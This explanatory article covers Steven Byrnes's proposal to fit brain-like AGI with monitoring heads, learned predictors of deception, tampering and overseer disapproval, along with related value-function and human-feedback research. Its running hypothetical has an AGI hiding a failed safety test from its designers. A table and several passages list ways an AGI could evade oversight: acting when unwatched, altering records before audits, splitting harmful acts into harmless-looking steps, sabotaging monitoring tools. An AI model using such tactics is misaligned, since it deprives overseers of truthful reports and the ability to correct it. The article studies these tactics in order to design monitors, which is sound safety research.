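# Monitoring heads in brain-like AGI: predicting disapproval, deception and irreversible harm

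## Brain-like AGI and its learned predictors

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (software that could do any intellectual work people can do) that would learn and plan by principles similar to those of the human brain. Nobody has built one. Suppose somebody does, and puts it in charge of a long engineering project. A safety test fails, and the system considers rerunning it under easier conditions and sending its designers only the second result. Before the system acts, the designers would like to know that the plan involves deceiving them. But the plan exists only as a pattern of activity inside a model that the system learned for itself, and nothing in that pattern is labeled "deception".

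A monitoring head is a learned predictor that designers would add to an AGI to forecast an outcome that matters for oversight, based on whatever the system is currently considering. The idea comes from a theory of the brain by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In his account, the brain already contains many small predictors, each of which learns from a signal that evolution supplies, and the designers of an AGI could supply other signals.

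Byrnes presents the theory as what he currently believes, not as the consensus of neuroscientists. An essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, whose author largely agrees with him, calls it "far from validated in its details". It is also uncertain whether AGI will be brain-like. Byrnes doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence, but many AI researchers disagree. The Asterisk essay concedes that if they are right, his model has little relevance to AI safety.

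### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (revised in January 2026), a chapter of his online introduction to the subject, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch. The parts that do form the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are random and useless to the animal, and experience gradually makes them useful. This process produces the world-model, a learned and unlabelled model of the agent and its surroundings, which the agent uses to predict and plan.

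The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are mostly innate and implement specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold or starting to reward the cortex for finding food when the body is short of it. It also sends the training signals. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a human learns to pursue social status, although their cortices use similar learning algorithms.

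It is difficult to connect the Steering Subsystem to concepts in the learned world-model. A mouse runs from an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a bird. The genome can wire up that reflex because the brainstem has its own simple visual system. It could not have used the visual cortex, because the cortex may or may not learn to represent expanding blobs, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons would do so. Learned concepts such as debt or popularity have no innate detector. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would face the same problem. They would write the Steering Subsystem before the world-model existed, so they could not write a rule that refers to the part of the world-model that represents deceiving the designers.

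Scientists disagree about how much of the brain learns from scratch. In a rough roundup of views in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes counts computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly on his side and expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker. They hold that evolution equips the cortex with specialised modules. If they are right, innate circuitry might connect to some concepts directly, and the brain would have less need for predictors to bridge the gap between innate circuitry and learned concepts. An AGI's designers would still face that gap if its world-model started from random settings, as most neural networks do.

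### One thought, from proposal to verdict

When a person at a desk thinks of eating a sweet, the thought comes from what Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, the part that holds the world-model and proposes thoughts and plans. It corresponds roughly to the cortex. A "thought" here is whatever the world-model currently represents, including a plan under consideration. The senses limit which thoughts are possible. Someone facing an empty desk, for example, can imagine a sweet there but cannot think they are looking at one. Within those limits, the Thought Generator selects one thought from a great many.

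The Thought Assessors then score the thought. Byrnes supposes that there are hundreds or thousands of them, each forecasting one signal, such as a sweet taste, pain in the arm, tears, or a release of the stress hormone cortisol. One forecasts valence, the signal for how good the thought is overall. Byrnes calls the full set of forecasts a scorecard. It has the same entries in every member of the species, whatever each individual has learned, so innate circuitry can use it. That circuitry cannot interpret a learned concept, but it can respond to a number that always arrives on the same line.

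The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as hunger and pain, and applies its rules. It may release hormones or trigger a reflex. It also sets the actual valence. If the valence is strongly positive, the thought grows stronger, leads to follow-up thoughts and starts to control the hands. If it is strongly negative, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another. Because a thought involves much of the cortex at once, the person mostly has to consider rival plans one at a time. The person thinks of the sweet, then of an apple, and returns to the sweet if the apple seems worse.

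Neither subsystem is an agent by itself. The Steering Subsystem does not understand the world and has no goals for the future, while the Learning Subsystem cannot sustain a thought that the Steering Subsystem scores badly. Byrnes points out that the fixed rules could assign a high valence even to the thought "I will alter my own Steering Subsystem", in which case the agent would act on it.

### How a predictor learns what to read

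A Thought Assessor learns from scratch. It receives context, which can be any activity in the world-model, relevant or not. Much of this context consists of latent variables, which are internal features of the world-model rather than raw sensory inputs or muscle commands. The Thought Assessor outputs a forecast and receives a supervisory signal, the quantity it should have forecast.

Suppose the feature for "I am about to eat a sweet" becomes active, and a moment later sugar reaches the tongue. The brainstem has innate taste circuits, so the Steering Subsystem can supply the true sweetness value, and the learning algorithm strengthens the connection from that feature to the sweetness forecast. If the sweet is actually a salt tablet, the algorithm weakens the connection. After some experience, the thought alone raises the forecast.

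Crying shows that a learned predictor can respond to thoughts far removed from the senses. Byrnes gives the example of imagining baby kittens shivering in cold rain. The features that represent this scene help a person recognise it in a picture and reason about what will happen to the kittens. The assessor that predicts crying has learned to use the same features as evidence, so merely imagining the kittens can bring on tears. It could learn this without a definition of a kitten, using only features that tend to come before crying and a signal of whether crying followed.

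This is supervised learning, in which the learner finds out afterwards what its output should have been. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives only a score for the outcome and has to discover better behaviour by trial and error. Learning can therefore be much faster where a supervisory signal exists.

### Deferring to a predictor and overriding it

A forecast that runs a fraction of a second ahead is enough to make someone flinch. It is not enough for planning. Byrnes extends its reach with a feedback loop, which he presents as a toy model and has not simulated. Write p(t) for the assessor's output at time t and s(t) for the supervisory signal. The learning algorithm adjusts p(t) towards the value that s takes a moment later, say at t + 0.3 seconds. The Steering Subsystem decides where s comes from:

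- In override mode, s(t) = R, a value that the Steering Subsystem works out from its own evidence, such as sugar on the tongue.
- In defer-to-predictor mode, s(t) = p(t). The Steering Subsystem has no good evidence either way, so it sends the assessor's own forecast back as if it were the truth.

While the Steering Subsystem defers, the assessor learns to match its own next output. There is no error, and nothing changes, unless new information changes the forecast, in which case the newer forecast corrects the older one. Ground truth enters only through overrides, which show whether the forecasts were right in the end. With enough experience, p(t) settles at the expected value of the next override, however far away that is.

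Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing pleasant has happened yet, but the Steering Subsystem defers to an assessor whose valence guess is positive. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits for warmth and touch override that guess. The two modes apply to each signal separately, so the brain can defer on valence while overriding on goosebumps. Byrnes expects real brains to blend the two modes by degrees.

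Byrnes argues that the assessor can learn to predict distant outcomes from few examples because latent variables stay active over time. "I am getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch may be enough to teach the assessor what the idea predicts. This answers the objection that, if a correction moved back only 0.3 seconds per attempt, a person would need about ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month in advance.

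The loop also allows a mistaken forecast to persist. Byrnes uses this to explain an anecdote by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. Burns stood terrified on top of a twelve-foot ladder for around 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's interpretation, the fear forecast kept confirming itself until the brainstem overrode it, which forced the body back to calm and so retrained the predictor. One anecdote doesn't prove that the brain works this way, but the behaviour follows from the equations above.

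A prediction from another assessor can also lead the Steering Subsystem to override the valence guess. For example, an animal that has learned to expect very salty water to be unpleasant might become dangerously short of salt. Its valence guess for the water is negative, but another assessor predicts the taste of salt, and the Steering Subsystem's rules for salt deprivation make the final valence positive. A monitoring head could influence the agent in the same way if designers allowed it.

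### The same parts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has names for most of these components. An actor selects what to do. A critic estimates how well things will go from here, and its estimate is called the value. A model predicts what would follow from an action, so the agent can plan without trying everything out. The Thought Generator is roughly an actor and a model combined, and the assessor that estimates valence is the critic. The other assessors resemble critics for quantities other than reward. Together, these learned parts and the Steering Subsystem's rules make up the agent's policy, meaning whatever determines the thoughts, plans and actions it adopts.

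Byrnes's valence guess corresponds only loosely to a textbook critic. The critic estimates the sum of all future rewards, V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E is the expected value and γ is a number below one that shrinks later rewards. The valence guess approximates only the next override. Byrnes observes that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad in memory as one that hurts for 20, though we would expect it to if the guess were a sum. A textbook reward also depends on the state of the environment and the action taken, whereas valence depends on what the agent is thinking. This difference matters more for oversight, because the system evaluates a plan while it is still only a thought, and a monitoring head could take its reading at the same moment.

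### Evidence for several teaching signals

If the brain trains many predictors on different things, it needs more than one teaching signal. Researchers have looked for such signals mostly in dopamine. In the classic account, dopamine neurons transmit a single quantity, the reward prediction error, or the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to choose a left or right port according to whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine tracked reward in the ventral striatum and movement in the tail of the striatum. The response in the tail shrank as each sound came to predict the mouse's choice, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. It did not change significantly when a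 reward was larger or smaller than expected. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this signal as an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. When they stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice, the mice became biased towards repeating that choice, while the same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect. The groups were small, with five to ten mice each, but the stimulation makes this stronger evidence than recordings alone.

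*Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* (Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports that in male mice, dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum also signal prediction errors as the animals learn which cues mean danger. Inhibiting the dopamine terminals there impaired that learning and exciting them enhanced it, but the mice did not need these neurons to link a cue with a reward. It is not obvious how a signal about actions and a signal about danger fit together in one region, though both results suggest that something other than reward drives the learning.

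Other findings make it doubtful that each channel carries only one signal. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded from two regions of the striatum in rats and found that dopamine in both tracked prediction errors about neutral cues as well as about reward. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) notes that individual neurons that respond to other events often carry reward errors at the same time. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) concludes that the single-number account seems insufficient but has not been refuted, and adds that part of the supposed teaching signal may instead regulate ongoing behaviour. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026), how the brain computes prediction errors and what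 kinds of information they cover remain controversial.

The closest match to Byrnes's bank of predictors may be in the fruit fly. The Asterisk essay describes the fly's roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each projecting to its own compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. There is now good evidence that mammals have several teaching signals. The claim that they have hundreds, each with its own predictor, rests mostly on Byrnes's reading of the anatomy, and he admits that his evidence is not very solid. Two of the 2025 results also come from the tail of the striatum, which is not where he places his predictors of bodily reactions. This matters less for engineers, who could attach a supervised predictor to a learned world-model whether or not the amygdala contains one. The larger uncertainty is whether future AGI will have this architecture.

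### Why evolution's signals are the wrong set

If engineers copied the human scorecard faithfully into the system with the failed safety test, it would forecast sweetness, pain, cortisol and goosebumps as the system considered sending only the second result. The designers could not use any of these forecasts to answer their question. Evolution favoured such forecasts because they prepare the body: an animal digests faster if its enzymes are ready before the meal, and runs better if its heart speeds up before the lion is in view. Software has no body to prepare. In a person, a forecast of rising cortisol might hint at guilt or fear of discovery, but that link depends on human social instincts, which an AGI would lack unless somebody worked out how to build them in.

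Byrnes does not expect that to happen by default. In *Two subsystems* he argues that a few innate drives, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for general intelligence, at least early in training. He thinks social instincts are not among them, because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of these instincts and are still competent. Beyond the necessary drives, programmers can add any they like, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell.

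Designers could also, in principle, write a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to implement it. As with the mouse's genome, part of the obstacle is that hand-written rules can't refer to a concept the system has yet to learn. A learned predictor could get around this problem, much as the crying assessor does with the kittens, but only if designers can train it on a later event or a person's judgement that settles whether the plan was deceptive.

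## How designers could add a monitoring head

Byrnes proposes replacing the whole scorecard in a brain-like AGI, so that it contains forecasts the programmers choose instead of the human brain's forecasts of cortisol and goosebumps. He last revised this proposal in January 2026. He presents it as brainstorming and says he holds these opinions more lightly than anything else in his introduction.

### Safety, task and interpretability heads

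Safety heads would score a plan on statements such as these:

- The plan involves being helpful.
- It does not involve the AGI tampering with its own learning process, code or motivation.
- It does not involve deceiving or manipulating anyone.
- Nobody gets hurt.
- It follows human norms, or at least consists of things an ethical person might plausibly do.
- Its impact is low by the standards of human common sense.

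Byrnes allows that helpfulness might cover all the other items, a view he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He would still keep them separate, because designers could then change their relative weights while the system runs, and the extra detail might add some safety. Tampering and deception have their own heads because he considers such plans both likely and dangerous, since an agent with almost any long-term goal has some reason to stop people from changing that goal. The item about norms is meant to catch acts that nobody thought to forbid, because requiring resemblance to ethical human conduct works more like a list of permitted acts than a list of forbidden ones. Byrnes doesn't think this item would be enough by itself.

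Task heads would forecast whether a plan will accomplish its task. His examples are reducing global warming, producing a better solar panel, and making the AGI's supervisor fabulously rich. He thinks motivating an AGI with these heads alone would obviously be catastrophic. He is not sure designers need them, since a helpful AGI would pursue its supervisor's aims anyway. They might still be useful for oversight, as a score to compare with the honesty score. If the AGI with the failed safety test considers a plan that scores very well for finishing the project and badly for honesty, someone should probably review the plan.

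Interpretability heads would only indicate what a thought is about. Byrnes suggests 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary, with labels such as "this thought has something to do with aardvarks". He expects machine-learning specialists to improve on this quickly, perhaps with language models or the hundreds of thousands of hand-labelled concepts in Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge. These heads would be silent, meaning that programmers would use their readings for testing, debugging and monitoring, but the AGI would not. In Byrnes's version, the safety and task heads would also help decide which plans the AGI keeps.

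### Ersatz interpretability

Byrnes calls what the heads provide "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of interpretability. He defines real interpretability as being able to look into any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing, how and why. The heads only provide answers to a fixed list of questions, and those answers are imprecise. A high reading on an "eating" head means that the thought involves eating, or things that have previously accompanied eating.

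He still has reasons to want the imitation. Some of what an AGI learns may be hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Understanding one entry in the world-model may take careful study, and there will be millions more, which will keep changing as the AGI learns. A company that pauses its AGI to re-examine them may lose out to a less careful competitor. A head, by contrast, gives its reading while the thought is still active.

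A fixed list of heads, such as the dictionary scheme, can miss a lot. If the AGI considers sending its designers only the second test result, the heads for "test", "result" and "report" would respond much as they would if it planned to send both. Single words also don't show who does what to whom, so a plan to deceive the designers could produce readings similar to those for a plan to warn them that somebody is deceiving them. A head for the whole statement "this plan involves deceiving someone" would avoid part of this problem, but designers have to think of each statement in advance. Byrnes also expects an AGI to invent concepts that no dictionary has words for.

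Byrnes guesses that an AGI running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second. With 30,000 heads, that would produce 300,000 readings a second, and he expects brain-like AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster than people. Software would have to pick out the few readings that a person should look at.

### Predicting an event that has not happened yet

A dictionary head describes the AGI's current thought. Many safety heads would have to predict later events, because an overseer may press a stop button long after the AGI first considers the plan that prompts this.

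Let c be the signal the head should forecast, for instance 1 on a step when the overseer presses stop and 0 on every other step. The correct output for the current thought is

V = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

This is the critic's formula with another signal in place of reward. c₁ is the signal on the next step, c₂ is the one on the step after that, and so on. As before, E is the expected value and γ (gamma) shrinks later terms, though here γ can be anything from 0 to 1.

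Nobody has to wait for the whole future before correcting the head. After each step, the learning algorithm applies the rule

V ← V + α(c + γV′ − V)

V is the head's output for the thought the AGI has just had, c is the signal that arrived on that step, and V′ is the head's output for the next thought. The arrow means "replace the old value with". The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between the old forecast and a newer estimate that includes one more step of real experience. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error each update corrects. Researchers call this method temporal-difference learning.

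Suppose the AGI considers leaving out the first test result, then drafts the report, then sends it, and the overseer presses stop on that third step, which ends the run. The signals are 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the correct value is 1 for the last thought, 0.9 for the one before, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first. If the head starts at zero everywhere and α is 0.5, repeated runs change its forecasts as follows:

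| | Considers leaving out the result | Drafts the report | Sends the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| After run 2 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After run 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the three thoughts have nothing in common, as in this table, the forecast spreads backwards by one step per run. But if a latent variable for "the designers will not see the first result" stays active during all three, as "I am getting lunch" does on the bus, a single correction at the end raises all three forecasts.

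If the overseer presses stop on only half of such runs, the correct value for the first thought drops to 0.405. A stop that is certain but comes only on the ninth or tenth step has nearly the same value. A single reading therefore depends on both how likely an event is and how soon it will come.

A discounted sum also leaves out the past. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) plots a game-playing agent's value estimates over one episode. They start very high and fall almost to zero, because by step 300 the agent has collected nearly every achievement except a diamond, which it finds only at step 610. A head that forecasts harm would behave the same way. Its reading could fall because the AGI had dropped the harmful plan or because the harm was already done, so designers would need a record of events alongside the forecasts.

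### General value functions

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) set out the general form of this idea in *Horde*. They observed that a value function predicts future reward, and that the same mathematics can predict other things. A general value function has four parts that the designer chooses: the signal to add up, a final value added when the prediction period ends, a rule for when that period ends, and the policy whose consequences are predicted. For example, to predict how many more moves a game will last, the designer sets the signal to 1 on every move and the final value to 0. The prediction period may end before or after the task does. They suggest that a racer's spouse, for instance, may care less about when the race ends than about when the racer comes home for dinner.

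Byrnes's toy model of a Thought Assessor fits this scheme, with c = 0 and γ = 1 in defer-to-predictor mode, and c equal to the override value R and γ = 0 in override mode. A dictionary head always has γ = 0, so the rule becomes ordinary supervised learning.

Designers could use the same freedom to separate how likely a stop is from how soon it would come. They would set the signal to 0 and γ to 1 while a job continues, and set the final value to 1 if the job ended with a stop and 0 otherwise. The correct reading is then the probability that the job will end with a stop.

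The choice of policy matters for oversight because the plain update rule learns what tends to happen when the agent carries on as usual. If the AGI usually drops deceptive plans soon after thinking of them, the overseer rarely presses stop afterwards, so the forecast for such a thought stays low even though carrying out the plan would end badly. The designers want to predict what would happen if the AGI went through with it. Sutton and colleagues allow for this kind of forecast. One of their examples is predicting whether a robot's light sensor would give a high reading if the robot followed a wall for as long as it could.

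The algorithm learns such answers from stretches of experience in which the agent happens to act as the question supposes, and adjusts for how likely the agent was to act that way. This method, called off-policy learning, needs at least some relevant experience, but designers would not want to collect it by letting an AGI carry out dangerous plans.

Sutton and colleagues built a system of many independent learners, called demons, which all learned at once from the same stream of experience. Each demon was responsible for one question. They ran the system on a mobile robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the state of its own motors, and report that it learned both long-term predictions and goal-directed behaviour. A demon could also use another demon's forecast as its signal. For example, one might learn what counts as being near an obstacle, and another whether following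 the wall leads there. Designers could combine monitoring heads in the same way to predict complicated outcomes, but an error in one head would then carry over into any head that uses its forecasts.

Engineers still use the method. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies it to forecasting when equipment will fail. It allows one function for the time a machine has left and another for the probability of each way it could break down. These functions need only a process to observe and a signal to predict, not a reward or an agent that acts. A monitoring head is similar, but the definitions assume fixed probabilities for what follows each state. An AGI that keeps learning will change what it does in a given state, so the correct forecasts will change too.

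Sutton and colleagues valued these functions partly because each has a clear standard of truth, which is how closely its forecast matches what follows. A head that predicts when the overseer will press stop is judged only against those presses, so it could be perfectly accurate and still miss every deception the overseer doesn't notice.

### How much each drive contributes

A forecast that a plan will end in a stop leaves open why the AGI finds the plan attractive. Byrnes suggested a way to find out in a 2021 post, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He expects an AGI's reward to be a sum of parts that its programmers can tell apart, such as a reward for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. A standard learner receives only the total. Byrnes would supply the parts separately and train a value output for each one, so that

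V = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

where V₁ is the expected discounted sum of the first part of the reward, and so on for all n parts. Splitting a reward like this is called reward decomposition. It works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, provided all the parts use the same γ and the same policy. The AGI still compares plans by their total value, so its choices stay the same.

Suppose the programmers work out that the AGI is thinking about its own thought processes. It may be looking for a way to sabotage their monitoring tools, or just for a better way to reason. Either thought may have a high total value, so the total wouldn't distinguish them. Programmers could use the separate values to see which innate drive makes the thought appealing. Byrnes imagines a mental habit that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with debugging code, and so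 on through ten more links until it reaches one of the AGI's innate drives. The separate values would still show which drive the appeal comes from, even if nobody understands the thought itself.

He gives an example of how people lose track of such links. When he first got a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. Later he found himself taking it out with no idea why, because the gesture had acquired some value of its own. A drive-contribution head would still connect the gesture with whatever drive had made Twitter rewarding.

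These heads would not replace the ones that predict events. The AGI might favor both the plan to send only the second result and an honest plan to repair the fault, because either would finish the project. The two plans could have nearly identical drive readings, but a good deception head would distinguish them. Conversely, two plans with the same forecast of a stop may attract the AGI for quite different reasons.

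A clear advantage of drive-contribution heads is that the AGI uses their sum to choose between plans, so programmers read the same numbers the AGI relies on. A silent head gives a separate estimate that may have little to do with how the agent chooses. But drive-contribution heads don't fully explain the agent's behavior. In Byrnes's proposal, the part of the system that proposes actions still learns from the total reward, and he notes that an agent may sometimes act from habit before weighing anything. The separate values would also let programmers immediately switch off one drive's influence on comparisons, which is control rather than monitoring.

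Byrnes found no earlier work of this kind, though he describes his search as extremely cursory. Readers who commented on *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* pointed him to several precedents, including Horde, successor features and OpenAI Five. With successor features, an agent learns a separate value for each of several features of its situation and combines them according to the current reward. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had extra prediction heads that were used mostly for interpretability and diagnostics, according to the reader who mentioned it. By August 2021, Byrnes had come to think that the brain does more or less what he had proposed.

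### What the head may read

A head can learn only from the latent variables that designers connect to it. Byrnes gives two reasons to limit these inputs, even though more information should improve the forecast. A head with a few well-chosen inputs learns faster, and a more accurate predictor isn't always better for the system as a whole.

Animals seem to have restricted inputs of this kind. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting. They do not easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive signals about taste but not sights and sounds, and that the predictor for freezing may receive signals about sights and sounds but not taste.

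If a head that predicts when the overseer will press stop can read a latent variable for "the overseer has gone home", it will learn, correctly, that nobody presses stop at night. This makes its predictions more accurate but less useful, because designers want to know whether the overseer would object to the plan. Without that variable, the head would have to rely more on the plan itself. But the world-model's variables are unlabeled, so designers cannot simply find this one and disconnect it. They could disconnect a whole region of the network or one stream of sensory data, as the rat's brain may do, but the head might still infer the overseer's absence from something else, such as the time of day.

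Timing also affects which inputs receive credit. When a rat or a person becomes sick, they develop an aversion to what they tasted a few hours earlier, because neurons in the brain's taste area stay in a flagged state for several hours after they have been active. The Horde algorithm similarly uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently active features that lets a late signal correct the connections from all of them. If an overseer takes an afternoon to review a plan, the head needs a trace, or a stored record of the thought, that lasts at least as long. Otherwise its learning algorithm will associate the objection with whatever the AGI is thinking about when the objection arrives.

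Byrnes adds that a head tends to keep relying on the first inputs that predict the signal well. Once they do, the error disappears and other inputs gain no weight, even if they would have generalised better. Designers may therefore want to find out which inputs a trained head depends on. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* shows one way to check. The game agent had no memory, so it was unclear how its value estimates could reflect its progress. Adding items to its inventory while leaving everything else unchanged generally lowered the estimate, which suggests that the inventory served as a record of what the agent had already done. A similar test on a monitoring head would change one thing about a situation, such as whether the overseer is present, and measure how much the reading changes.

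### Time horizon and form of the output

Sutton and colleagues treat 1 − γ as the chance that the question ends at each step. The head therefore predicts an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. When γ is 0.9, that is ten steps, or one second for an AGI that has ten thoughts a second. Predicting a day ahead would require a γ of about 0.999999. Designers might prefer to end the question at a natural point, such as the end of the project, or to use steps longer than a single thought.

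Designers could also run several heads on the same signal with different values of γ. If a stop is certain but won't come until the twentieth step, a head with γ = 0.9 should read about 0.14 and one with γ = 0.99 about 0.83. If there is an even chance of a stop on the next step and none after that, both should read 0.5. Comparing the two readings lets designers tell a distant danger from an uncertain one, which they couldn't do with either head alone.

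A head could also output a whole probability distribution rather than an average. Suppose one plan is certain to cause a minor harm that counts as 1, while another has a one per cent chance of causing a harm that counts as 100. Both have an average of 1, but most overseers would want to be able to tell them apart. Byrnes also suggests that an unusually wide distribution could indicate that the AGI's training did not prepare it for its current situation. That sign would be ambiguous, because a head that is well trained on coin tosses should also give a wide distribution for them. A badly trained head may also give a narrow distribution in a situation unlike any in its training.

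### Size and computing cost

A monitoring head would probably require little extra computation. Byrnes reasons that replacing one value output with 20 would add a few per cent at most, because the connections to the output are a very small fraction of most neural networks. He estimates that the part of the human brain that computes value has about a hundredth of the volume of the neocortex. The added computation would be several times greater if each signal also had its own learned policy, but a monitoring head doesn't need one because it only predicts.

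The evidence from working systems is old and comes from much simpler learners. In Horde, the computing and memory needed per time step stay constant however long the robot runs, and the work for each demon grows in proportion to the number of features it reads. White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) report in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* that their group had already learned thousands of general value functions accurately and in real time on a mobile robot, though all for a single policy.

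Byrnes says it is "not impossible" that even ten million heads would add only one per cent to an AGI's computing needs, though he admits he doesn't know. If the world-model had a trillion connections and used each of them once per thought, one per cent would allow the heads ten billion connections in total. That is 1,000 for each of ten million heads, or more than 300,000 for each of 30,000 dictionary heads.

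The difference matters because size probably affects accuracy. Byrnes thinks the human predictor of valence has orders of magnitude more neurons than the predictor of salivation and is therefore far more accurate. A thousand connections might be enough to recognise that a thought has something to do with dogs. Deception is harder to recognise, so designers might reasonably put more resources into a few large safety heads than into millions of small ones. Every head also needs a training signal, and with 30,000 heads the labelling could easily cost more than the computing.

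### Whether errors may reshape the world-model

Training a neural network involves calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. The calculation runs backwards from the output. If it starts at a monitoring head, it passes through the head's own connections and then, unless something prevents it, into the world-model that supplies the head's inputs. A stop-gradient prevents this by passing the inputs forward unchanged but treating them as constants in the backward calculation, so the head's error adjusts the head but not the world-model.

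Machine-learning researchers often want the errors from extra predictions to train the rest of the agent. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes general value functions as auxiliary tasks, extra predictions that help an agent learn features useful for its main objective. It also describes agents that generate and refine their own prediction tasks. Self-generated tasks may suit a trading system, but they are less useful for oversight because people have to know what each forecast refers to.

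A monitoring head could be more accurate if its errors also updated the world-model. If the world-model has no latent variable that distinguishes hiding a test result from summarising one, a head behind a stop-gradient has to infer the distinction from other variables, and may fail. Without the stop-gradient, the head's errors could train the world-model to represent the distinction.

Without a stop-gradient, training the head also changes the agent, even if the head is silent, meaning that its output goes only to a log. If the head is trained to predict stop presses, the training would improve the AGI's own representation of when its overseer will step in. An AGI that wanted to avoid interruption could use this when it plans. It might well learn the same thing anyway by modelling the people around it, but training the head would help it do so. With a stop-gradient and a silent output, designers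 can add, retrain or remove the head without changing the AGI, but the head can't use anything that the existing world-model fails to represent.

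## Predicting an overseer's disapproval

Disapproval is easier to label than deception or irreversible harm. When an overseer presses stop, software can record the time and the AGI's current thought, and nobody has to work out what the AGI intended or whether the damage is permanent. But the record covers only what the overseer did, and a plan may be bad even if nobody objects.

### Choosing the signal

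An overseer can stop a whole job, give a piece of work a low rating, block one action before it takes effect, or object weeks later after an audit. These signals differ in delay, in cost, and in how easily the AGI could influence them:

| Signal | Delay | Cost | How the AGI could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | From seconds to weeks, depending on when trouble shows | Low per press, but somebody has to be watching | Hide the trouble, or act when nobody is watching |
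| Rating | Short, if people rate each step | Some time for every item | Make the work look better than it is |
| Blocked action | None, since the block comes first | Constant attention, and the AGI has to wait | Split a harmful act into steps that look harmless |
| Later audit | Weeks or months | Expert time, so only a few jobs get one | Alter the records before the auditors arrive |

Audits are probably the hardest signal to influence, provided the auditors pick jobs at random and keep their own copies of the records. They are also the slowest, so a head trained only on audits would have few examples to learn from. Designers could combine the signals, using frequent ratings to train the head quickly and occasional audits to correct it.

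If the overseer has only a stop button, a step where they don't press it could mean that they checked the work and found nothing wrong, or that they weren't watching. If designers record both cases as 0, the head learns to treat unchecked work as acceptable. If they discard every step without a press, the head is trained only on stops and learns to predict one every time. A separate button for "I checked this and it is fine" would solve the problem, but it would give the overseer more work.

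### Predictors trained on human feedback

Researchers were training predictors of human approval well before Byrnes made his proposal. Knox and Stone introduced a framework called TAMER in *TAMER* (2008) and developed it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). A person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback on action a in situation s, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

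TAMER predicts only immediate feedback (γ = 0), because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. Its learning algorithm also skips any step without feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Skipping these steps works because trainers give both praise and criticism.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents averaged about 66 lines per game. The published methods Knox and Stone compared them with had learned little by then, although the best cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Another 19 people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. These agents acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the algorithm spread the feedback from each key press over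 the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Knox and Stone left the cases that matter most for oversight, hidden behaviour and delayed results, to future work.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate a person's decisions about which of an agent's actions to block. The person watched the agent learn a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold low enough that it should miss almost no such actions, and it took over from the person for the next 12 to 24 hours of play.

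The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong, where a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. It did the same for other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. It was equally successful in Space Invaders, where the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.

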